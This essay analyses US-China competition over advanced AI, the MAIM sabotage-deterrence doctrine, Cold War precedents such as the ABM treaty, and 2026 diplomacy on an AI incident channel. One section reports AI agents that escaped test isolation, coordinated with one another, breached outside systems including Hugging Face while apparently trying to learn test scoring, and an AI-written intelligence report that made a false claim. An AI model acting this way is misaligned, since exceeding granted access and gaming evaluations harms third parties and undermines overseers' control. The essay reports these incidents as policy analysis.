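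A frightened government can also act early without attacking anyone. An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that a state might launch an unfinished and unsafe AGI to beat its rival. It describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. The threat of sabotage could add to this pressure, since a state that expects an attack on its project has a reason to finish before the attack comes.

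### Washington and the Chinese bomb

By early 1963 John F. Kennedy regarded a Chinese nuclear weapon as one of the greatest dangers the world would face. He feared it would make Beijing bolder in Asia. That July he asked Averell Harriman, his negotiator at the test ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. Over the following year American officials studied conventional air strikes, sabotage by agents and raids by commandos from Taiwan.

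The State Department's planning staff argued against an attack. They expected a small Chinese arsenal to change little, because the United States could destroy China but China could not destroy the United States. Beijing would know this and remain cautious. An attack might miss sites that American intelligence had not found, and China could rebuild whatever it lost. An unprovoked attack would also make the United States look like the aggressor to its allies.

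On 15 September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it unprovoked. They kept the option of attacking in reserve in case war broke out for some other reason, and decided to approach Moscow again, but the Soviets remained uninterested. China tested its bomb on 16 October. American analysts had seen the test tower in satellite photographs but expected the test to come later because they thought China was short of plutonium, but the bomb used enriched uranium.

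China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and its weapons encouraged India to develop its own. But the Chinese bomb did not drive the United States out of Asia, and in 1972 Richard Nixon travelled to Beijing to improve relations. In hindsight, the attack would have been a serious mistake.

The case shows that a government can fear a rival's new weapon, plan to prevent it and still decide to live with it. But the United States held back mainly because it judged that a Chinese bomb would not change much. It already had more than 25,000 nuclear warheads, so China's arrival as a nuclear power did not threaten American survival. A government that expects the first to reach AGI to win would make the opposite judgement, which makes the case less reassuring about a race to AGI. The United States also doubted that an attack would work and feared the consequences. Those reasons would still apply, but a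 leader who expected permanent defeat would give them less weight.

### The hair-trigger charge

Rehman and colleagues argue that MAIM would make this kind of decision routine. Because it is so hard to tell when a rival's research has become dangerous, they write, each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race itself. A government that saw its rival approaching superintelligence would consider sabotage with or without a doctrine, so they think it is better to agree on red lines, an escalation ladder and inspections in advance. The 1963 case supports them to some extent, since Kennedy considered a preventive attack without having a doctrine for one. But it also supports their critics, because officials had to make a new case for attack each time the idea came up, and opponents had time to win the argument.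 Under a standing policy of sabotage, with the means already prepared, those who wanted to hold back would have to argue their case instead.

Inspections would probably reduce the danger. In the earlier example, the government that put its loss at 1,000 attacked on a 30 per cent suspicion because finding out took too long. If inspectors could confirm or dismiss the suspicion while sabotage still had an 80 per cent chance of success, waiting would be worth 231, compared with 210 for attacking at once. But if the chance of success fell below 73 per cent before the inspectors reported, the government would do better to attack without waiting. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* finds a related problem in a model of two rivals who cannot directly observe whether the other is complying. Verification becomes less effective as AGI seems closer, because there is less time left to punish cheating.

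The effect of an escalation ladder is less clear. A ladder is supposed to make limited sabotage less likely to lead to war, which reduces the harm the saboteur expects from attacking. Suppose that harm falls from 30 to 10 in the example. The government that puts its loss at only 100, which used to wait for better evidence, now gains 14 by attacking at once and 12 by waiting, so it no longer waits. Strategists noticed a similar effect in the nuclear age, when rivals who were confident that a small clash would stay small had less reason to avoid one.

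Frelinger and Mueller offer a different explanation for the instability. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast about their strategy, Frelinger attributes much of it to "self-induced fears about the consequences of AGI". If they are right, governments could still fear each other whether they dropped MAIM or adopted all of its safeguards.

Evidence could narrow the dispute. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, a government that learned its rival's red lines would stay further from them, declare more of its data centres and raise fewer false alarms. If Rehman and colleagues are right, that government would hide more of its work, and both sides would put more sabotage units on alert. No government has announced such red lines for AI, so the nearest evidence comes from nuclear programmes. After bombing Iraq's reactor in 1981, Israel declared that it would not let its enemies build weapons of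 mass destruction. Syria later built a reactor anyway, but it did so in secret and disguised the building, as the declaration had given it good reason to do. But Syria may have thought it could escape notice, which would be harder for a country building one of the world's largest data centres.

### What players do in war games

War games could test the dispute more directly, and RAND has built one that comes close. In Breakwater, the United States and China compete to develop advanced AI. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (April 2026), the game explores when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how their beliefs about the path and timing of AI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. The team had only begun to play when RAND published the report, which offers initial observations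 and hypotheses.

Early plays of Breakwater can show which actions occur to people, but not how often governments would take them. The game would test MAIM better if RAND ran the same scenario many times, giving half the groups published red lines and an agreed escalation ladder, and the other half neither. The designers could also privately vary what each team believed about the value of being first. Fewer attacks in the groups with red lines and a ladder would support Hendrycks and Khoja's argument, particularly if this held when both teams expected the first to reach AGI to win.

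Other games look at what happens after an attack. RAND ran seven two-hour sessions between June 2025 and April 2026 in which players, including former federal officials, acted as American policymakers. In the scenario, China stirred up anger over AI safety and jobs lost to AI, and the campaign ended in physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that the players struggled to decide who was responsible and how to respond in time, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack were hard to tell apart. They also doubted that ordinary diplomatic, economic and cyber responses would be enough. The designers wrote the Chinese attack into the scenario, so the game cannot show whether Beijing would launch one. But the players' difficulties suggest that Washington could spend the first days after an act of sabotage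 arguing about what had happened.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which players acted as a committee of the president's most senior national security advisers. There too, the international response depended on whom the players held responsible.

In MIRI's games, secret sabotage slowed both projects but didn't stop either. This may mean that covert attacks are less likely to cause escalation than Rehman and colleagues fear, though the players had nothing real to lose.

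### Would sabotage start a wider war?

A missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre would leave little doubt about who was responsible. According to the introduction to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations could remain covert, which weakens any threat to punish them. The victim's response would therefore depend on the method of attack as well as the damage.

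States have absorbed serious attacks without going to war. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Washington called it a targeting error, but many Chinese believed it was deliberate. Beijing suspended military talks and allowed protests outside American diplomatic buildings, but used no force. Each government later paid for the damage to the other's buildings. When Israel destroyed Syria's hidden reactor in 2007, it said nothing in public, which made it easier for the Syrian government not to respond. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese hackers had gained access to networks that run power, water and transport in the United States, and that this would let them disrupt these services in a future conflict. Washington removed some of the malicious software and issued warnings.

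These cases suggest that a limited or deniable attack on an AI project would not automatically lead to war. They also suggest that silence helps, because a public message puts pressure on the victim's leaders to respond. This is awkward for Hendrycks and Khoja, who want sabotage to carry a message. However, none of the three attacks took away something the victim thought its survival depended on. The embassy was not part of a race, Syria was too weak to fight Israel, and the hackers had not yet damaged anything.

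A victim that expects the first to reach AGI to win would fear most that the saboteur was about to finish first. It would most naturally respond by attacking the saboteur's own project, which is close to the mutual sabotage that Root's model predicts. The exchange might stay limited if both sides struck only data centres, but it would be harder to contain if those data centres also served the armed forces. The Pentagon buys computing services from the same large American companies that train or host frontier models, so an attack meant to stop a training run could also interrupt military work. American commanders might then mistake it for the start of a war over Taiwan.

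The prospect of retaliation will deter some sabotage. In the earlier model, a government that put its loss from the rival's victory at 100 would accept up to 80 in harm for sabotage with an 80% chance of working. If the victim had only a 50% chance of identifying the saboteur, it would have to threaten more than 160 in harm to deter the attack. Even a credible threat of a serious conventional war might not stop a government that put the loss at 1,000.

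Strong retaliation would also undermine MAIM. If the United States achieved the guaranteed retaliation that Mazarr wants, China would not dare to sabotage American projects, and the threat of sabotage would no longer restrain American laboratories. MAIM needs retaliation to be mild enough that a threatened state will still act. More severe retaliation would protect each state's projects from attack but weaken the restraint on AGI development, and milder retaliation would do the reverse.

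### Intrusions that nobody ordered

Retaliation and sabotage both presuppose that somebody decided to attack. In 2026, AI systems broke into outside computers without anyone deciding that they should. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test would be scored. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

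These events are well established because the companies reported their own failures and METR examined the largest one. An OpenAI model also got into Australian government servers. Australia's prime minister said it happened in June, but the news broke in late September, on the second day of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) argues that the incident raised the prospect of AI systems committing hostile acts without a political decision.

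The time it took to trace the intrusions is worrying. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, according to its technical report. That was a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had made it public. During that week, OpenAI could not have told the American government what had happened because it did not know. If the agents had entered a Chinese laboratory instead, Beijing would have found skilled hackers working from an American AI company's computers and heard an honest denial from Washington. A hotline would not have helped until OpenAI had worked out what had happened.

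MAIM would make an accident like this more dangerous in one respect. Today a Chinese laboratory that discovered an intrusion would probably suspect theft. If both governments had publicly adopted sabotage as policy, the laboratory would have reason to suspect the first step of an attack on its project, and might respond in kind. Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that with a shared escalation ladder, Beijing would at least know that the step was a small one. That would offer some protection, provided that stray agents did not cause damage that looked like a larger step. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) lists autonomous agents that trigger crises among the dangers that neither country can manage alone, so both have a reason to report accidents quickly.

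AI can also mislead the people who decide whether to use force. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, relays a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model that spring to write an intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The report claimed that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept it. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, which summarises an analysis in The National Interest, senior officials learned the claim was false before anyone acted on it. The public account depends largely on CNN's reporting, so it is less firmly established than the laboratory intrusions.

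Biddle's title probably goes too far, because intercepting one ship would not necessarily have led to war. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, and American warships followed it for weeks. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. Beijing was furious, but the crisis ended there because inspectors could check the accusation by searching the ship. If an AI-written report claimed that a Chinese laboratory had started an intelligence recursion, officials could not check it the same way, and a president who expected the first to reach AGI to win might not think there was time to check at all.

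## Could an agreement rest on mutual vulnerability?

A president with no time to check whether an alarm is real would be safer if both governments had set some rules in advance. Washington and Moscow agreed on such rules for nuclear weapons while planners on both sides were still preparing to win a nuclear war. This is the closest precedent for two governments that each privately expect whoever reaches AGI first to win.

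### Planning to win a nuclear war

In 1977 the Harvard historian Richard Pipes argued in *Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War* that Soviet strategists had never accepted mutual assured destruction. The year before, he had led Team B, a group of outside experts who challenged the CIA's estimates of Soviet strategy. He read Soviet doctrine as teaching that the better-prepared side could survive and win a nuclear war. He pointed to Soviet civil defence, the size of the Soviet missile force, and the Second World War, which the country won despite losing about 20 million people.

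Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat who had worked on arms talks with Moscow, replied that Pipes had confused the duties of Soviet officers with the beliefs of Soviet leaders. Armies plan to win whatever war comes, and such plans don't show that politicians think a war is worth starting. Later evidence mostly supports Garthoff's view of the leaders. For *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995), John Hines and colleagues interviewed former Soviet officers and officials. One general recalled a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev had to press a button to launch missiles with dummy warheads. Brezhnev turned pale, his hand shook, and he kept asking his defence minister whether it was really only an exercise. The interviews took place after the Soviet collapse, when former officers had reason to make their side look peaceful. But they also described detailed plans to fight with nuclear weapons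 in Europe, which they could have left out.

Brendan Green argues in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) that the United States also spent the later Cold War trying to escape mutual vulnerability. It put several warheads on each missile, made its missiles accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos, and got better at tracking Soviet submarines. A 1982 Pentagon planning document required American forces to be able to "prevail" in a long nuclear war. Green sees arms control as part of this effort, because limits on the number of missiles let Washington compete on quality, where it expected to do better.

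### The treaty that kept both sides exposed

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972, banned either side from defending its whole country against long-range missiles. Each could defend two small areas, one around its capital and one around a missile field, with at most 100 interceptors in each. In 1974 they cut this to one area each. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The United States defended a missile field in North Dakota, but Congress had the site shut down within months of its completion. The treaty also banned anti-missile weapons based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outwards, so that they could warn of an attack but not easily guide interceptors.

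Each side watched the other with its own satellites, without on-site inspections, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide what it was building. A joint commission discussed anything suspicious. These measures were enough because a nationwide defence needed very large radars, which took years to build and were easy to photograph.

In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside the Soviet Union. Moscow said it was for tracking spacecraft. It did not agree to dismantle the radar until September 1989, and the following month it admitted that the radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty survived the six-year dispute because one misplaced radar did not threaten the American ability to retaliate. The United States and China would not have six years to settle a dispute over a suspected intelligence recursion.

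The hope of escaping mutual vulnerability strained the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty more than cheating did. In 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a shield against Soviet missiles. Two years later his administration claimed that the treaty allowed tests of space weapons based on new physical principles, but Congress refused to fund them. At Reykjavik in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would keep the research in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without a deal. By 1993 the programme had cost about 30 billion dollars and had not deployed a shield. Its prospects had been poor throughout, but the hope that it might succeed was enough to block an agreement that both leaders wanted.

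George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001 and withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002 to build defences against states such as North Korea. The United States later deployed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California against long-range missiles, far too few to stop the roughly 1,500 strategic warheads that Russia kept ready. Russia objected but was no less able to retaliate. China had more to worry about because its arsenal was much smaller. The United States estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 in 2024. Chinese officials have long complained about American missile defences, but the defences are probably only one reason for the growth.

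### Belief, technology, cost and retaliation

A shared belief in mutual vulnerability does little to explain why the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would drive an arms race. Kosygin answered that defending one's own people was moral, but his government signed the treaty five years later. Nixon signed it too, although he had publicly objected to a strategy that might leave a president with no option but the mass killing of enemy civilians. This history is encouraging for an agreement between governments that think differently about AI.

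Technology explains more of why nuclear rivals stayed vulnerable to each other. An attacker could add warheads and decoys for less than a defender spent on interceptors to stop them, so neither side could end its vulnerability by spending more on defense. Saboteurs have no comparable assurance that attacking an AI project will cost less than defending it. Hardening a project takes money and time but might work well enough, so a government that broke a treaty on AI could reasonably expect to get away with it.

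Cost also made an agreement easier. In August 1969 Nixon's missile defence programme survived a tied Senate vote only because the vice-president voted for it, so Nixon was trading away something that Congress might soon have stopped funding. By contrast, private companies pay for most AI development and expect to profit from it.

The secure second strike probably mattered most. Neither government had to trust the treaty, because a government that cheated would have needed years and thousands of interceptors to protect itself, and its rival could have built more missiles in the meantime. The ability to sabotage an AI project is less secure, because it could weaken as the project advances and fail when a state most needed it. AI rivals still have nuclear weapons, which, if Fearon is right, would protect the loser of the race from conquest. A government that trusted them to do so would not expect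 the first to reach AGI to win everything.

The nuclear precedent is also weaker because Nixon and Brezhnev gave up a missile shield that did not work, while governments limiting AI research would be giving up something they expected to work. A Soviet officer who believed a nuclear war could be won could not act on that belief unless a war began, but a government that expects the first to reach AGI to win can act on its belief every day by working toward AGI.

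### An agreement about AI projects

An American–Chinese agreement based on mutual vulnerability could combine the measures that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. The two governments would declare their large data centres, leave them unprotected against each other's attacks, admit inspectors, agree on an escalation ladder and report accidents through a dedicated channel. Sabotage would remain the last resort if one side cheated. The table gives estimates of how a government that privately expects the first to reach AGI to win would treat each part. These are judgements about incentives, since no government has yet faced the choice.

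| Part of the agreement | Would it sign? | Would it comply? | Would it stay in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres | Yes, because satellites already show most of them | Mostly, except for a site it wanted to hide | Yes |
| Ban on hardening | Only if it thought its rival would gain more from hardening | With burial, but probably not with computer security | Until it was ready to make a bid |
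| Inspection | Only if it expected to learn more than it revealed | Until it had something to hide | Until inspectors came close to its main project |
| Escalation ladder | Yes, because this limits no research | Unclear before a crisis | Until a mild step failed to stop its rival |
| Incident channel | Yes | For accidents that its rival would discover anyway | Yes |
| Sabotage as a last resort | Not in writing | It would act if it expected to lose | It would keep the ability in any case |

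Such a government would accept the parts that required little sacrifice. Whether it accepted inspection and the ban on hardening would depend on how it rated its chances in the race. Suppose, using invented numbers, that winning is worth 100, losing minus 100 and a working agreement 0, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival would cheat on the agreement and win. The agreement would then be worth minus 10 on average. If racing did no other harm, a government would sign only if it put its own chance of winning below 45 per cent. Two governments that agreed about the odds would never both sign, because their chances would add up to 100 per cent and so could not both be below 45.

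Now suppose that a race would also lower each side's payoff by 40 on average, through sabotage, war or loss of control. Each government would then sign if it put its chance of winning below 65 per cent, so both could sign in a close race. Mutual vulnerability can therefore support an agreement by making a race worse for both. Without inspections, however, a government might think its rival had an even chance of cheating and winning, and the threshold would fall back to 45 per cent.

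A government confident of victory is much harder to satisfy. If it gave itself an 80 per cent chance, the race would have to cost it more than 70 before it signed. If winning and losing also mattered ten times as much to it, the cost would have to exceed 700. Donald Trump told a Fox News correspondent in November that "we're leading in AI by a lot" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*). If both governments are optimistic about winning, each will expect to give up more than the other by signing.

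The ban on hardening most resembles the 1972 treaty, and it could likewise limit only what satellites can see. Satellites could detect excavations and air defences around a data centre, but not stronger passwords, better software or stricter vetting of staff, all of which companies need against criminals. A ban that outsiders could check would therefore cover protection against missiles but let computer security improve. Over time, missile strikes, the most dangerous kind of sabotage, might remain possible while the milder kinds stopped working. The two governments could offset this only by giving inspectors more access as security improved.

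Leaving such an agreement would also be more dangerous than leaving the missile treaty. Bush's six months' notice caused little alarm because a working national defence against Russia was decades away, if it was possible at all. A country that withdrew from an AI agreement might already own the chips it needed for an intelligence recursion. Its rival would probably see the notice as the start of a bid to reach AGI first and might attack before the six months were over. A government that wanted to leave would then do better to cheat in secret. To avoid this, an agreement could require a withdrawing state to shut down part of its computing power before the notice expired, so that its rival had time to respond. A government that expected the first to reach AGI to win would dislike that clause more than any other, because it would give the rival that time.

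### Cooperation under threat

Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". They argue that wary rivals would halt voluntarily only if each could detect and stop cheating. Escalation ladders, transparency and verification would give them that ability. Even reluctant states might give in to pressure and join arrangements that benefit both sides.

The Cold War gives the idea some support. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments, and within a year they had set up a direct communications link and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The Soviet Union also became more interested in limiting missile defences once the United States had started to build its own.

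But Wildeford and Delaney worry that if Washington negotiated because Beijing had threatened American data centres, opponents could portray the president as weak and giving in to blackmail. To avoid this, the president might reject a settlement that was good for the country. They add that fear of war might instead push Washington into a settlement that it should refuse.

Kennedy faced the same problem in 1962, when he agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement over Cuba, but only if Moscow kept the promise secret. An agreement on AI inspections could not stay secret, because Chinese inspectors would be visiting American companies. A formal treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. China's leaders could hardly present American inspections accepted under threat of attack as a success, because the Communist Party's account of modern history centres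 on foreign powers that forced unequal treaties on a weak China.

The objection is strongest against a one-sided demand to open laboratories or face sabotage. It is weaker against rules that bind both sides equally and free each side from its promises if the other breaks them. The 1972 treaty did not mention nuclear retaliation, though everyone knew the treaty depended on nuclear weapons. An agreement on AI could similarly leave out sabotage, so neither government would have to defend a text that permitted foreign attacks on its companies. But the escalation ladder would then be undefined in public, and Hendrycks and colleagues want it to be clear. The two governments would have to discuss it privately, among officials who had some reason to believe each other.

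### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by December 2026

The two governments have begun with the part of such an agreement that limits neither of them. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the two sides. At the end of Xi Jinping's subsequent state visit to Washington, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

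The U.S. and Chinese accounts nearly match. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which promise an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", another round in November and an incident channel. The White House text refers throughout to super intelligence, and the Chinese text to AI. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but China's announcement did not use it. The difference matters little while the two sides are only talking, but a treaty limit on "super intelligence" could cover every chatbot in one language and almost nothing in the other.

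The two governments also want different things from the dialogue. Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", and that China felt the same. China's own summary said the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that people must keep it under control. A reporter then asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether Beijing had moved towards the narrower American focus on security and warnings. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Sputnik's Chinese service.

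The arrangement does not slow either country's research, and it has no means of verification or enforcement. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, therefore treats it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and reduces the risk of accidental escalation. This description is fair, and such measures are useful even between governments that expect the first to reach AGI to win. A government planning a bid for AGI would still want to avoid a war over a stray AI agent, and it could join the dialogue without giving up any part of the bid.

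The incident channel would need a good deal of preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably appoint technical staff. He thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. How long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information, because reporting an escaped agent would also show the rival what it could do. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. With that threshold, neither government would have to report an intelligence recursion that had not yet caused such harm.

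In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a way for the two countries to warn each other promptly, and said he also expected to discuss keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He added that their interests would not always coincide. The dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

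Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed a second round of the dialogue for 27 November, but in December Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism as unclear. Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The dialogue also depends on the trade talks that produced it, so a new quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt it. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

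Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions. The Chinese account, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) shows, was more general and said Xi told Trump they should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would operate or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They also have not said which operations count as major or how involved a person must be. The promise covers the use of AI in war and would not affect a race to build it.

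That week Trump also said that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But according to Interfax-Ukraine, he told the summit that the United States opposed anything that could control or restrain super intelligence, and that "we will not let that happen". Three days before the leaders met, his administration tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Beijing would probably ask for access to chips in return for accepting limits on its research, so the new restrictions moved Washington away from the most obvious deal.

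Experts from the two countries have gone further than their governments, proposing rules for military AI in a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to BOL News. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only people to have the authority to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on another country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would also bar AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons. He proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without that definition, both sides could claim to have kept control while allowing very different degrees of autonomy.

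Neither government has adopted the proposals. They would not limit the race to AGI, but they would help with one problem of mutual sabotage, because an accidental attack on a nuclear command system is the most likely way for a small incident to become a war. A government that expects the first to reach AGI to win could accept them while giving up almost nothing. The two militaries could discuss a hotline in their existing working group on crisis communication, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But the experts doubt that the existing military channel could keep up with a fast crisis.

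Specialists in both countries also seem to worry about AI that can improve itself. At a forum in Hong Kong, according to Free Press Journal, senior Chinese AI figures rejected the recent American calls for a slowdown. Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount", but also that restrictions should target systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. In the United States, Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. The two ideas differ, and neither man speaks for his government. Still, a limit on self-improving AI may be easier to negotiate than a general slowdown, and it is close to the line that Hendrycks and colleagues want deterrence to protect.

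An agreement of that kind would need records that inspectors could examine, and American companies are only starting to produce them. On 3 December, members of Trump's AI task force met with companies that had signed his voluntary accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors will work for the companies that hire them, and China would need an equivalent before either government had anything to exchange.
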